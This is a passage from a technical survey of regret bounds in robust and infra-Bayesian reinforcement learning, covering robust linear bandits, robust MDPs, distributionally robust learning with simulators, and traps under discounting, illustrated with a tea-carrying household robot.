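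The thesis covers models that fix one conditional probability and leave the rest to nature. For example, suppose the robot can cross the kitchen in many ways, and d numerical features x_a (speed, distance from the table and so on) describe each crossing a. The tea arrives (reward 1), spills (reward 0), or someone in the kitchen takes the cup and carries it (reward 0.8). The hypothesis θ is that, when nobody takes the cup, the tea arrives with probability x_a·θ. It does not restrict how often people take the cup. The equation is

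μ(arrives) − (x_a·θ) · (μ(arrives) + μ(spills)) = 0.

F becomes linear in z if z is the vector (z₀, z₁), the first term is multiplied by z₀, and z₁ replaces θ. The hypotheses are then the vectors (1, θ), so Z is d + 1 and W is 1. If x_a·θ is 0.7 for some crossing, its set ranges from "someone always takes the cup" to "nobody takes it, and the tea arrives 70% of the time". The crossing guarantees the smaller of 0.8 and 0.7. If nobody ever takes the cup, the problem is an ordinary linear bandit with yes-or-no rewards.

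### Two geometric parameters

Kosoy's regret bound contains two quantities, R and sine, that have no counterpart in ordinary linear bandit theory. Both concern how reliably a distribution that nearly satisfies the equations is close to the model's set.

R acts as a generalised condition number that compares how strongly F responds to changes in μ under different actions and hypotheses. In the kitchen example, if the probabilities change by 1 in total, F changes by at most the larger of q and 1 − q, where q = x_a·θ. This maximum change lies between 1/2 and 1. R is the ratio of the largest maximum change to the smallest across actions and hypotheses, so here it is at most 2.

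The other parameter, sine, measures the angle at which the solutions of F = 0 meet the walls of the probability simplex, where some probability is zero. A shallow angle makes learning hard. Suppose a model for three outcomes requires

μ₃ = 0.01 · (μ₁ − μ₂ − μ₃).

A prediction that puts all probability on outcome 2 violates this equation by only 0.01. A change of about 0.01 would satisfy the equation but make μ₃ negative. Since μ₃ cannot be negative, every allowed distribution gives outcome 1 a probability of at least 1/2, and the nearest one differs from the prediction by 1 in total. The prediction is therefore about a hundred times farther from the model's set than from the solutions of the equation. In general, this ratio is at most 4(1/sine + 1), and in the kitchen example it never exceeds 2.

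### Optimism and the factor Z²

Kosoy's algorithm for this setting, IUCB, builds on the optimistic UCB family. The thesis describes one such algorithm, by Dani, Hayes and Kakade, for ordinary linear bandits. It keeps an ellipsoid of plausible parameters around a least-squares estimate and plays the action with the highest predicted reward under any parameter in the ellipsoid.

With set-valued models, an optimistic learner picks the hypothesis with the highest maximin value among those it has not ruled out. It can test this hypothesis because F is linear in μ. If nature uses a different distribution in every round but always satisfies F(a, z, μ) = 0, the average of those distributions satisfies the equation too. If the average outcome is close to the model's set, the average reward is close to or above what the hypothesis guarantees. Otherwise the learner has evidence against the hypothesis.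 R and sine affect the regret because they determine how precise this test is.

IUCB's regret after T rounds is at most of order

Z² · (1/sine + 1) · R · √(WT),

up to logarithmic factors. The numbers of actions and observations do not appear in this bound.

The regret bound must depend on dimension. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case of robust linear bandits, and Dani, Hayes and Kakade proved that regret in ordinary linear bandits with d features can be of order d√T. Kosoy also proves lower bounds on how regret scales with sine and with R for particular families.

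A better regret rate is possible when there is a positive gap between the best action and the next best. For ordinary linear bandits, let g be the gap between the highest and second-highest expected rewards among the extreme points of the action set. If g > 0, the algorithm of Dani, Hayes and Kakade has regret of at most 3,072 · d²(ln T)³/g + 2. Kosoy proves a separate bound for IUCB when the gap is positive. As with UCB1, such a bound does not improve the worst-case exponent of T for a class in which the gap can be arbitrarily small.

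### From Z² to Z

Appel and Kosoy reduce Z² to Z with the general algorithm E2D. Their Theorem 3 bounds the coefficient, for ε < 1/e², by

dec^f_ε(𝓗) ≤ 16 · (1/sine + 1) · R · √(WZ) · ε · ln(1/ε).

The proof uses a minimax theorem so that the learner can know nature's distribution over models before it acts. The learner draws a model from that distribution and plays that model's best action. Its regret against a model is at most the distance between the estimate and that model at that model's best action. The information the learner gains depends on the distances at the other models' best actions.

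Learning is hard when each model differs from the estimate at its own best action and hardly anywhere else. With N unrelated arms, N models can differ from the estimate in this way. In a linear class of dimension Z, the models' errors are combinations of at most Z independent directions, so models that differ from the estimate at their own best actions must also differ from it at many of the others. Appel and Kosoy make this precise by showing that a quantity called the disagreement coefficient is at most Z, which gives the factor √Z in Theorem 3.

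A second factor √Z comes from estimation. Proposition 6 bounds the covering number by

𝒩(𝓗, ρ) ≤ (4(1/sine + 1)RZ/ρ² + 1)^Z,

which means that the dimension of the class is at most 2Z. The estimator's inaccuracy β is then of order Z ln T, and ε = √(β/T) is of order √(Z/T), up to logarithms. Multiplying T by √(WZ) · √(Z/T) gives Z√(WT), so the regret is at most of order

Z · (1/sine + 1) · R · √(WT).

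The dependence on dimension now matches that of ordinary linear bandits. For Z = 10, replacing Z² with Z reduces the number of rounds needed to reach a given regret per round by a factor of about 100.

The constants in the bound are large. If Z is 10, W is 1 and (1/sine + 1)R is 4, the bound falls below one unit of regret per round only after about six billion rounds. It establishes the growth rate of regret but is little help in estimating how many rounds a learner would need in practice.

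### Selections and 1-bounded robust MDPs

A finite robust MDP has S states, A moves and H steps per episode. For each step h, state s and move a, it specifies an imprecise belief M(h, s, a) over the next reward and the next state. Appel and Kosoy use the term "selection" for the rule by which nature picks from these sets, given the trajectory so far.

The hypothesis class contains every 1-bounded robust MDP with the given S, A and H. A robust MDP is 1-bounded if nature has a selection under which the expected reward from any step to the end of the episode is at most 1 for every state, move and policy. This is weaker than requiring every episode's total reward to be at most 1. For example, suppose the robot earns 1 for each of up to 30 deliveries in a morning, but the family can always limit it to one delivery by standing in the way. This model is 1-bounded, even though the robot's total reward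 can reach 30 when the family stays out of the way.

Each set may be any unknown convex set, so this class is much broader than the special case that Lim, Xu and Mannor studied in 2013.

### One inequality per state

This freedom makes the class infinite-dimensional, because describing an arbitrary convex set can take infinitely many numbers. The covering argument for linear bandits therefore fails. Appel and Kosoy avoid the problem by learning a smaller class of simpler models, which they call partial halfspace robust MDPs.

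A halfspace model recommends one move for each step and state. It allows every distribution for the other moves. For the recommended move, it allows every distribution that satisfies a single inequality,

E[r + f(s′)] ≥ c,

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. The function f assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each state, and c is also between 0 and 1. Both may depend on the current step and state.

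Every 1-bounded robust MDP has a substitute of this kind, and backward induction gives one. Let V_h(s) be the largest expected reward that the learner can guarantee from step h and state s to the end of the episode. The substitute recommends a move that attains this guarantee, with f = V_{h+1} and c = V_h(s). For example, suppose the robot is in the hall, and its best move leads to either the living room, from which it can guarantee 0.9, or the kitchen, from which it can guarantee 0.4. There is no immediate reward. If the worst allowed distribution leads to the living room with probability 0.6, the guarantee in the hall is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. The substitute keeps only the requirement

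0.9 · μ(living room) + 0.4 · μ(kitchen) + E[r] ≥ 0.7.

Every distribution that the original model allows satisfies this inequality, so the substitute is true whenever the original is. The substitute also has the same maximin value. The value can't be higher, because the substitute gives nature more choice. Working backwards from the last step shows that a learner that follows the recommended moves still gets the original guarantee, so the value can't be lower either.

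In any environment consistent with the original model, the benchmark and the reward the learner collects are the same for both models, so low regret against the substitute implies low regret against the original. The learner doesn't need to know which substitute belongs to the true model, because it runs its algorithm on the whole class of halfspace models.

### The √T bound for robust MDPs

Appel and Kosoy replace the Hellinger distance between whole trajectories with a sum over steps. At each step, they compare the estimate's prediction for the next reward and state with the set M(h, s, a), and average the squared distances over the trajectories that the estimate predicts. Before comparing, they convert a reward between 0 and 1 into a coin toss with that success probability. Their general regret bound, Theorem 1, also holds with this measure of error.

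Theorem 4 bounds the modified coefficient by

dec^f′_ε(𝓗, M̄) ≤ 2√(2(HSA + 1)) · ε.

It requires the estimate to change continuously with the policy and to predict trajectories that the policy could produce. For the robot with H = 5, S = 10 and A = 2, the bound is about 28ε. The earlier bound for N unrelated arms, ε√(2N), would be about 47 million times ε for the robot's 2^50 deterministic policies.

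The proof constructs a single randomised policy that explores and earns at the same time. At each step and state, the policy treats the A moves as the arms of a small bandit. The value of a move is its predicted reward, including a bonus for states about which the learner has little information. If the policy reaches a state with probability P, its bonus is at most of order A/(γP), where γ is the weight on information in the offset DEC. The chance of collecting this bonus is P, so each state and step contributes at most of order A/γ to the regret. Adding these contributions over all H steps and S states gives the bound

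offset DEC ≤ 2(HSA + 1)/γ,

where the extra 1 comes from the start of the episode. By Proposition 1, adding γε² and minimising over γ yields Theorem 4.

A rarely visited state could get a very large bonus, so the proof caps the value of every state at 1. The cap is safe because the guaranteed value from any state in a 1-bounded model is at most 1. The construction is also circular, since the bonuses depend on how often the policy visits each state, and the policy depends on the bonuses. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem shows that some policy is consistent with its own bonuses.

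Theorem 5 provides the estimator for halfspace models. Its error bounds are

β(T, δ) = O(HS² ln T + HS ln(HSAT/δ)),

α(T, δ) = O(H√T · ln(1/δ)).

The term HS² matches the number of unknown quantities, since each of the HS step-state pairs has S values of f, one for each next state, and one value of c.

The regret bound follows from Theorem 1 with δ = 1/T. Up to logarithmic factors, β is of order HS², so ε is of order √(HS²/T). The main term in the regret is then

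T · √(HSA) · √(HS²/T) = H√(S³AT),

and the optimism bound α adds only H√T. The class of all 1-bounded robust MDPs with fixed S, A and H is therefore learnable with any exponent above 1/2.

### Comparison with the T^(2/3) bound

Tian and colleagues had already achieved sub-linear regret in 2021, for Markov games in which the opponent's moves are hidden. Their algorithm does not learn the transition probabilities, because the hidden moves make this impossible. For each step and state, it keeps one estimated value and runs a separate adversarial bandit algorithm. The bandit's reward is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state.

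An opponent can make old estimates misleading by changing its behaviour, so the algorithm gives more weight to recent visits. A parameter G ≥ 1 controls how much more. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

√(GH⁵SAT) + HT/G + H²S.

The first term rises with G because the algorithm effectively uses less data, and the second term falls because the estimates adapt faster. With G = 1, the bound is linear in T. For T ≥ H³SA, the best choice of G grows like T^(1/3), and the regret is then at most of order H²(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3).

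Although the players in these games move at the same time, the bound also applies to many robust MDPs. The opponent's hidden move can be a rule that fixes a response to each action the learner might take, which has the same effect as seeing the action first. There may be a huge number of such rules, but the bound does not depend on how many moves the opponent has. This derivation, which is in neither paper, covers robust MDPs in which the state and move determine the reward, every set has finitely many corners, and nature ignores the earlier steps of the episode.

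Tian and colleagues allow a total reward of H per episode, which accounts for one factor of H in their bound. Without that factor, the bounds to compare are

H · S^(3/2) · A^(1/2) · T^(1/2) and H · S^(1/3) · A^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

Ignoring constants and logarithms, Appel and Kosoy's bound has a better exponent of T than the older bound but is smaller only once T exceeds S⁷A. This takes about 4,400 episodes with three states and two moves. For the robot with ten states and two moves, it takes 20 million mornings, or about 55,000 years, at which point both bounds allow a regret of H/S², or 0.05, per morning.

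### Adapting to how much the opponent changes

The T^(2/3) bound has the same exponent against an opponent that never changes, although √T is achievable there. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues removed this weakness and also strengthened the benchmark to the empirical Nash value, which allows the opponent only the behaviour it actually showed. Up to factors that depend on H, S and A and logarithms, their regret is at most of order

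min{√T + (CT)^(1/3), √(LT)}.

C measures how far the opponent's behaviour at the visited states deviates from one fixed strategy, summed over all steps and episodes. L is one more than the number of times the opponent switches policy. With a fixed opponent, C is 0 and regret is of order √T. In the worst case, C is of order HT and the bound returns to T^(2/3). If the opponent switches policy once, halfway through, C may be proportional to T, but L is only 2, so regret is again of order √T.

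The algorithm divides the visits to each state into epochs, each 1 + η times as long as the last, and restarts the state's bandit algorithm in each one. The regret is of order ηC + √(T/η), so frequent restarts (a small η) help against a changing opponent but waste data against a stable one. Because the learner does not know C, an outer algorithm adjusts η. It compares the reward optimistically predicted for the current run with the reward collected. If the shortfall becomes too large for a stable opponent to explain, it starts a new run. After enough such shortfalls, it reduces η.

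In November 2026, Liu and colleagues proved that this epoch method's worst-case regret is at least of order T^(2/3) if η is fixed in advance. Even in a two-step game, an opponent that changes policy at most once can cause regret of that order. The adaptive version avoids regret of this order against the same opponent because L is at most 2.

Old averages can mislead the learner. Suppose that over a million episodes, a state at the second step causes no loss in the first 990,000 and a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. The average over all visits is at most 0.01 at the end. Over those last 10,000 episodes, the learner at the first step receives estimates that add up to at most 100, while the actual losses add up to 10,000. Shorter epochs reduce this error but require more relearning. If an epoch lasts about W episodes, relearning the decisions in each epoch adds a total of order T/√W to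 the regret, and the delay in adapting adds order W. The two terms balance at W = T^(2/3).

### √T regret against any hidden opponent

The November paper also contains a new algorithm, which achieves √T against every opponent. Its empirical Nash-value regret is at most of order

H^(3/2) · S_total · √(AT),

up to logarithmic factors, where S_total counts the states at all steps together. Liu and colleagues developed the algorithm and its proof with help from OpenAI's GPT-6.

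The algorithm considers many candidate tables, each listing a predicted future loss for every state. For the robot in the hall at step 3, one table may list a loss of 0.2 and another 0.6. For each table and state, the learner also keeps a distribution over moves, which it trains assuming the table is correct.

After an episode, the learner checks each table for consistency. At every visited state, it compares the table's prediction with the immediate loss plus the table's prediction for the next state. If that sum is larger, the first prediction was too optimistic, and the learner lowers the table's weight. The same update, a form of online mirror descent, also adjusts the distributions over moves.

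The weights of the tables reflect whole episodes, but the learner must choose a move at each state separately. Using the same weights everywhere could let the predicted losses drift away from the policy's actual loss, as happened with the old averages, so the learner computes a separate mixture of tables for each state. If it always followed the table with the lowest predicted loss at that state, no opponent could make the predicted changes along the episode add up in a way that masked a loss. But that table may have very little weight, which would make learning from it very noisy. The learner therefore chooses the mixtures that minimise the sum of the drift and a penalty for this noise, in the worst case over all transitions that a hidden opponent could cause.

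A simplified version of the proof shows where √T comes from. There the learner sees the expected result of every move, which removes the factor √A. With learning rate λ, the regret divided by H is at most of order

S_total²/λ + S_total · λT.

The first term comes from finding the right table, and the second from drift and noise. The sum is smallest when λ is of order √(S_total/T), and the sum is then of order S_total^(3/2) · √T. The full proof handles ordinary feedback and improves the dependence on the number of states.

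Ordinary MDPs are the special case in which the opponent has only one move, and their worst-case regret is at least of order H√(S_total · AT). The new bound therefore has the best possible dependence on T and A, and exceeds this lower bound by a factor of √(H · S_total).

### Why neither √T bound implies the other

Appel and Kosoy's bound does not imply the 2026 result because its turn-based benchmark is lower. The 2026 result does not imply their bound either, because a selection may depend on the whole trajectory. The opponent in the 2026 papers commits before the episode to a policy that may depend only on the step and the current state. For instance, a selection allows the family to block the hall at step 5 because the robot spilled tea at step 2, even if the state no longer shows any trace of the spill. Encoding the trajectory in the state would allow this in the 2026 setting, but the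 number of states would grow exponentially with H.

In the cases that both results cover, the 2026 bound is smaller when the number of states at each step, S, exceeds the number of steps, H. S_total is then HS, and rescaling rewards so that an episode's total is at most 1 turns the 2026 bound into H^(3/2) · S · √(AT), compared with H · S^(3/2) · √(AT) for Appel and Kosoy. For the robot's ten states and five steps, the 2026 bound is smaller by a factor of about 1.4.

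### Computing time

The known algorithms with √T worst-case regret are impractical to run. For robust linear bandits, Appel and Kosoy's estimator needs one bettor for each model in a cover. With Z = 10, (1/sine + 1)R = 4 and a million rounds, the bound on the cover's size is about 10^78. For robust MDPs, the learner must also find a fixed point over all randomised policies in every episode.

The November 2026 algorithm stores up to (HT + 1)^S_total tables. For 1,000 mornings of five steps, with ten states at each step, this limit is about 10^185. Memory grows in proportion to the number of tables, and Liu and colleagues' bound on total computing time grows in proportion to that number raised to the power 7/2.

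| Algorithm | Nature's move | Growth of worst-case regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Hidden and simultaneous | T^(2/3) | Polynomial |
| Appel and Kosoy | After seeing the learner's move | √T | No efficient method known |
| Liu and colleagues, February 2026 | Hidden and simultaneous | T^(2/3), or √T if the opponent changes little | Polynomial |
| Liu and colleagues, November 2026 | Hidden and simultaneous | √T | Exponential in the number of states |

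Xie and colleagues have a polynomial-time algorithm with √T regret for the case where the learner can see the opponent's moves. Appel and Kosoy cite it, but they consider visible moves an unnatural assumption for robust learning. The robot sees that the tea has spilled, but not which of the distributions allowed by its model produced the spill.

In both settings, it is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret without seeing these moves. Appel and Kosoy pose it for robust MDPs, with regret of order √T times a polynomial in H, S and A. Liu and colleagues ask whether their own √T guarantee can be achieved in polynomial time. The definition of learnability allows regret to grow as any power of T with exponent below 1, and the method of Tian and colleagues already achieves such regret in polynomial time in the games it covers.

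## Training in one environment and being judged on the worst nearby one

In the robust MDPs of the previous section, nature picks distributions while the robot learns, and those choices affect the robot's reward. Much of the research on online robust reinforcement learning uses "robust regret" for a different setting, where the robot trains in one fixed environment, often a simulator. Each policy it tries is scored by how well it would do in the worst nearby environment.

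### Robust regret

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, use the standard definition. An ordinary MDP, called the nominal MDP, generates all the data. Around each of its transition distributions lies a ball, which contains every distribution over next states within a distance ρ. The robust value of a policy μ is

V_rob(μ) = min over transition rules P in the balls of E_{P,μ}[total reward in an episode].

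If the learner uses policy μ_t in episode t, its robust regret after T episodes is

Σ_t [max over μ of V_rob(μ) − V_rob(μ_t)].

The learner knows the radius and the type of distance but not the nominal transition probabilities. The reward it collects in training does not appear in the formula.

If M is the robust MDP formed by these balls, Appel and Kosoy's REG(π, M, T) uses the same benchmark up to reward scaling, but the rest differs.

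| | Robust regret | REG(π, M, T) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | The nominal MDP, in every episode | Any environment consistent with M |
| Unknown to the learner | The nominal transition probabilities | Which models are true and what nature will do |
| When nature chooses | Only in the score, separately for each policy | During learning, given the past |
| What counts | Each policy's value in the worst case | The reward the learner collects |

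### A state that training never shows

Lu and colleagues prove that robust regret can grow linearly for every algorithm. Their example has three steps and two states: the robot's way to the living room is either clear or blocked. The robot earns 1 for each step at which the way is clear. Every episode starts with the way clear, and in the simulator a clear way stays clear. If the way were blocked at step 2, the robot could wait or ring a bell. One of these moves would clear the way with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.7, but the robot does not know which.

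The balls use the total variation distance, so with ρ = 0.2 nature can shift up to 0.2 of the probability from one next state to another, even to a state that the simulator never reaches. In the worst case, a clear way becomes blocked with probability 0.2 at each step, and the two moves succeed with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5. The robust value is therefore

- 1 + 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 2.58 with the better move,
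- 1 + 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 2.54 with the other.

In training, every policy earns 3 and the way is never blocked, so the robot gets no information about the two moves. Whatever algorithm it uses, it plans the wrong move at least half of the time on average in one of the two versions of the problem. Its robust regret in that version is at least 0.02T, or 200 after 10,000 episodes. If the moves succeed with probabilities p and q in the nominal MDP, the lower bound is ρ(p − q)T/2. Lu and colleagues join copies of the example end to end to obtain a lower bound of order ρHT for episodes of H steps.

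Lu and colleagues call the problem the curse of support shift, because the worst case can put probability on states outside the support of the training distribution. Giving every state a positive probability does not solve it. If the simulator blocked the way with probability 2^(−H), then with H = 30, a robot would see a blockage about once in a billion episodes. An earlier paper by Dong and colleagues claimed √T regret whenever training transitions can reach every state, but Lu and colleagues found an error in its proof.

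The difficulty disappears if the learner can set the simulator to any state. Trying each move a hundred times with the way blocked would almost certainly identify the better one. The lower bound applies to learners that must play every episode from the start.

### Assumptions that restore sub-linear regret

One remedy is to assume fail states, a set of states that give no reward and that the nominal MDP never leaves. Suppose the cup can break, after which the robot earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The worst nearby model then moves the 0.2 of probability to the broken cup instead of the blocked way. The robust value becomes 1 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.44 for every policy, so the move the robot would make when blocked no longer matters.

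Lu and colleagues use a more general assumption, called vanishing minimal value, under which the best robust value from some starting state is zero. If V is the value of the next state and its minimum is zero, they show that

min over the total variation ball of E_P[V] = (1 − ρ) · min { E_P[V] : P(s′) ≤ P*(s′)/(1 − ρ) for every s′ },

where P* is the nominal distribution. Nature moves a share ρ of the probability to a zero-value state, where no decision can matter. The rest stays on states that training can reach. In their application to inventory control, an emergency state with no further reward plays the part of the broken cup.

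Their algorithm, OPROVI-TV, estimates the nominal transition probabilities from counts. It then computes robust values with a bonus for rarely tried moves and follows the policy that looks best. With S states and A moves, its robust regret is at most of order

√(min{H, 1/ρ} · H²SAT),

up to logarithmic factors. At ρ = 0 this is the best possible rate for ordinary MDPs. A larger radius makes learning easier, because nature can send the learner to the worst state with probability ρ at every step. The advantage of being in a good state then lasts only about 1/ρ steps.

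He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, replace the zero-value state with a condition on how often training visits each state. Their supremal visitation ratio C is the probability of visiting a state in the worst case divided by the probability of visiting it in training, maximized over all policies, steps and states. In the example with the blocked way, C is 0.2/0, or infinite. They prove a lower bound of order √(CT) on robust regret, and their algorithm ORBIT achieves √(C · H⁴S³AT) for total variation balls, up to logarithmic factors. In a small simulated problem, the learned policy got worse as C increased.

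### Rare states under other distances

Two other common choices for the ball are the χ² divergence, Σ (P − P*)²/P*, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P ln(P/P*). Neither allows nature to reach a state that is impossible in training. The table shows the largest probability nature can assign to a single next state when the radius is 0.1.

| Probability in training | Total variation | KL | χ² |
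|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| One in a million | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.0003 |

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, argue that rarely visited states therefore cause no difficulty under these two divergences. Their algorithm, published in 2026 as *ORVIT*, resembles OPROVI-TV but needs neither fail states nor a bounded visitation ratio. They state regret bounds, up to logarithmic factors, of

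- √(H⁴(1 + ρ)SAT) for χ² balls,
- e^(H²) · √(H⁴SAT/(P_min · ρ²)) for KL balls.

The KL bound assumes that every transition possible in training has a probability above P_min, which limits how rare a transition can be. The bound's exponential factor is about 72 billion for a five-step episode.

The χ² bound grows only polynomially with H, which cannot hold for every nominal MDP if its constant is universal. In a counterexample that is not in these papers, a robot making a delivery passes up to 30 doors in a row. At each door in the simulator, a helper takes over with probability 1/2 and completes the delivery. If no helper appears at any door, the robot must choose between two routes, one that always succeeds and one that always fails. The robot earns 1 if the delivery is completed and 0 otherwise.

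With ρ = 1, the χ² ball at each door contains the distribution in which the helper never appears, because (1 − ½)²/½ + (0 − ½)²/½ = 1. The robot therefore faces the choice in every episode in the worst case, but only about once in a billion episodes in training. Over the first T = 2^29 training episodes, it has at least an even chance of never facing the choice, so its robust regret is at least T/4 under one of the two possible answers. With n doors, the same argument gives regret of at least T/4 at T = 2^(n−1), although the numbers of steps and states grow only in proportion to n. For large n, this regret exceeds √T times any polynomial in n.

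Regret can still grow like √T when H and ρ are fixed. If training reaches a state with probability d after h transitions, the state's worst-case probability is at most √((1 + ρ)^h · d) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The learner's error at that state shrinks like 1/√(dT), so the error times the worst-case probability is at most of order √((1 + ρ)^h/T), however small d is. The constant in front of √T may therefore have to grow exponentially with H, as it does in the example with the doors.

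### Large state spaces and several players

The bounds above depend on the number of states. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025), Ghosh, Atia and Wang replace this number with a measure d_BE, the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension. The learner has a class of candidate functions for the robust value of each state and move. Roughly, d_BE is the length of the longest sequence of state distributions in which each one can reveal an error that the earlier ones left undetected. The regret is of order

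H · B · √(d_BE · T),

up to logarithmic factors and an approximation error, where B bounds a loss function that the algorithm uses to compute worst cases. The result assumes that applying one step of robust planning to a candidate function gives another function in the class. It also excludes transitions that are impossible in training, which requires an extra assumption for total variation balls. For finite MDPs with χ² balls, the paper derives a bound that is again polynomial in H, so the example with the doors applies to it as well.

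*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) notes that low-dimensional structure is not sufficient in the robust setting, because the states common in the worst case may differ from those common in training. It proves sub-linear regret for a class of two-player games by explicitly assuming that the training data cover the features that matter in the worst case. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Liu, Wang and Xu (2026) study single learners whose transition probabilities are linear in d features, in a setting that also has fail states. They achieve regret of order dH · min{1/ρ, H} · √T.

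The July 2026 revision of Lu and colleagues' paper combines the two kinds of adversary. An opponent with visible moves plays during training and may change its policy after every episode, while shifts in the transition probabilities affect only the score. Under a version of the vanishing minimal value assumption, robust regret is of order min{H, 1/ρ} · HS√(ABT), where B is now the number of moves available to the opponent. The two adversaries cannot be merged into one, because only the transition shift may depend on the move the learner has just made.

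### Neither kind of regret bounds the other

The blocked-way example also shows that sub-linear REG does not imply sub-linear robust regret. Suppose the hypothesis class consists of two robust MDPs with ρ = 0.2, which differ in which move is better. The robot effectively has two policies to choose from, so the class is learnable in Appel and Kosoy's sense, with regret of order √T. If nature blocks the way often, the robot can find out which policy earns more. If nature never blocks it, the robot earns 3 per episode, above the benchmark of 2.58. But when the same learner trains in the simulator, its robust regret is at least 0.02T for one of the two MDPs.

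A shorter version of the example shows the converse. Every episode starts with the way blocked, and the robot only chooses between waiting and ringing. It can now observe the simulator's success rates of 0.9 and 0.7 directly. The robot again tries each move 100 times and then keeps to the one with the better record. The robust values of the moves are 0.7 and 0.5, so over 10,000 episodes its robust regret is about 20, nearly all of it from the 100 trials of the worse move. If the number of trials is proportional to ln T, robust regret grows only logarithmically.

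If nature acts while the robot learns, it can make the trial results misleading, as in the earlier two-arm example. Without leaving the balls, nature can swap the two success rates during the trials and then lower the chosen move's rate to 0.5. The regret against the benchmark of 0.7 per episode is about 1,940 after 10,000 episodes, and it grows in proportion to T if the trials remain a small share of the episodes.

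### Simulators and homes

Robust regret suits a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a home with a fixed policy. Spills in the simulator do no harm, and the designer wants to know how many episodes it takes to find a policy that will still work in the home. A regret bound can be used to estimate this, because if the designer picks one of the T training policies at random, its expected shortfall in robust value is the robust regret divided by T. For OPROVI-TV with H = 5, S = 10, A = 2 and ρ = 0.2, a shortfall of 0.1 takes on the order of 250,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds in the home only if the home's transition probabilities lie within the chosen balls around the simulator's.

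Ghosh, Atia and Wang give another reason for adding up robust values during training: a learner in a real environment must limit its worst-case risk while it explores. But robust regret still assumes that the data come from one fixed MDP. This assumption fails from the first day if a family sometimes clears a path and sometimes does not.

REG is the better measure for a robot that learns in the home itself, because it counts the cups the robot actually spills while the family reacts to it. The designer needs a suitable hypothesis class instead of a simulator and a known radius.

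## One unbroken interaction: discounting and irreversible mistakes

A robot that learns in a real home can permanently break a cup. The set-valued models of Appel and Kosoy handle such damage badly, because each model allows the same distributions in every round. Suppose a trip through the hall succeeds with probability 0.7 while the cup is whole, and a trip through the kitchen may break the only cup. Every trip after a breakage fails, so a true model has to allow failure with probability 1 by either route in every round, including the first. The model's maximin value is then 0, and a robot that breaks the cup on its first trip has no regret under that model.

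Kosoy and Appel's earlier theory, infra-Bayesianism, can describe lasting damage. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces it as a mathematical framework for studying learning and intelligence. The agent acts in one endless sequence of steps, and each hypothesis is a set of environments, called a law, in which the next step can depend on the whole history. Under one such law, the hall works with probability 0.7 until a kitchen trip breaks the cup, and never afterwards. Always taking the hall then guarantees 0.7 per step, while a robot that breaks the cup early gets far less.

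### Regret under a discount factor

An endless sum of rewards can be infinite, so the theory gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total reward is

U_γ = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

which lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does. The number 1/(1 − γ) plays the part of T. For γ = 0.999 it is 1,000, and the first 1,000 steps carry 63% of the weight.

If the hypothesis is a single environment θ, the regret of a policy π is

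Reg(π, θ, γ) = max over π* of E_{θ,π*}[U_γ] − E_{θ,π}[U_γ].

If the hypothesis is a set Λ of environments, the worst case replaces both expectations:

Reg(π, Λ, γ) = max over π* of min over θ in Λ of E_{θ,π*}[U_γ] − min over θ in Λ of E_{θ,π}[U_γ].

A class is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each discount factor, such that for every Λ in the class, Reg(π_γ, Λ, γ) tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls the version for ordinary environments non-anytime learnability, because the agent may use a different policy for each γ.

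This definition does not require regret to shrink at any particular rate. Regret of order T^p over T rounds corresponds to discounted regret of order (1 − γ)^(1−p), but discounted regret that shrinks only as fast as 1/ln(1/(1 − γ)) also counts as learning. The definition also takes the limit separately for each hypothesis, so the earlier class with one arm for each natural number counts as learnable.

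More generally, a countable class is learnable whenever all its finite subclasses are. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* proves this by letting the agent prepare for the first n hypotheses and increasing n slowly as γ approaches 1. The post also shows that the agent can learn such a class by planning with a prior. Suppose each hypothesis has a positive prior weight, and for each γ the agent picks the policy with the lowest weighted average regret. That average tends to 0 because some family of policies learns the class. The regret against a hypothesis of weight w is at most the average divided by w, so it tends to 0 too.

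### A first move that cannot be undone

Some classes with only two ordinary environments are unlearnable. In an example that goes back to Marcus Hutter, the first move determines every reward. In one environment, moving left first gives a reward of 1 at every step, and moving right first gives 0 at every step. In the other environment, the two moves have the opposite effects.

If the agent first moves left with probability p, its expected total reward is p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second. The best policy for each environment earns 1, so the regrets are 1 − p and p. The larger of these is at least 1/2, and a fair coin toss achieves exactly 1/2. The calculation is the same for every γ, so a more patient agent does no better. The agent finds out which environment it is in after one step, when it can no longer use the information.

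A state like the one with no reward is called a trap. If we put both environments into a single law, the agent can still end up in a trap, but it has no regret even then, because the best guarantee under that law is 1/2 and the coin toss achieves it.

### Resets, recovery and advice

If the agent returns to the start after each episode, it can toss a coin to choose its move in the first episode, learn from the result which move is right, and make that move in every later episode. Its expected regret is half an episode in total, or 1/(2T) per episode.

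Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that some episodic definitions of regret achieve the same effect without a physical reset by comparing the agent in each episode with the best policy from the state the agent has reached. In Hutter's example, an agent that makes the wrong first move earns nothing in 1,000 episodes, but only the first episode adds to this kind of regret because no policy could have done better after that.

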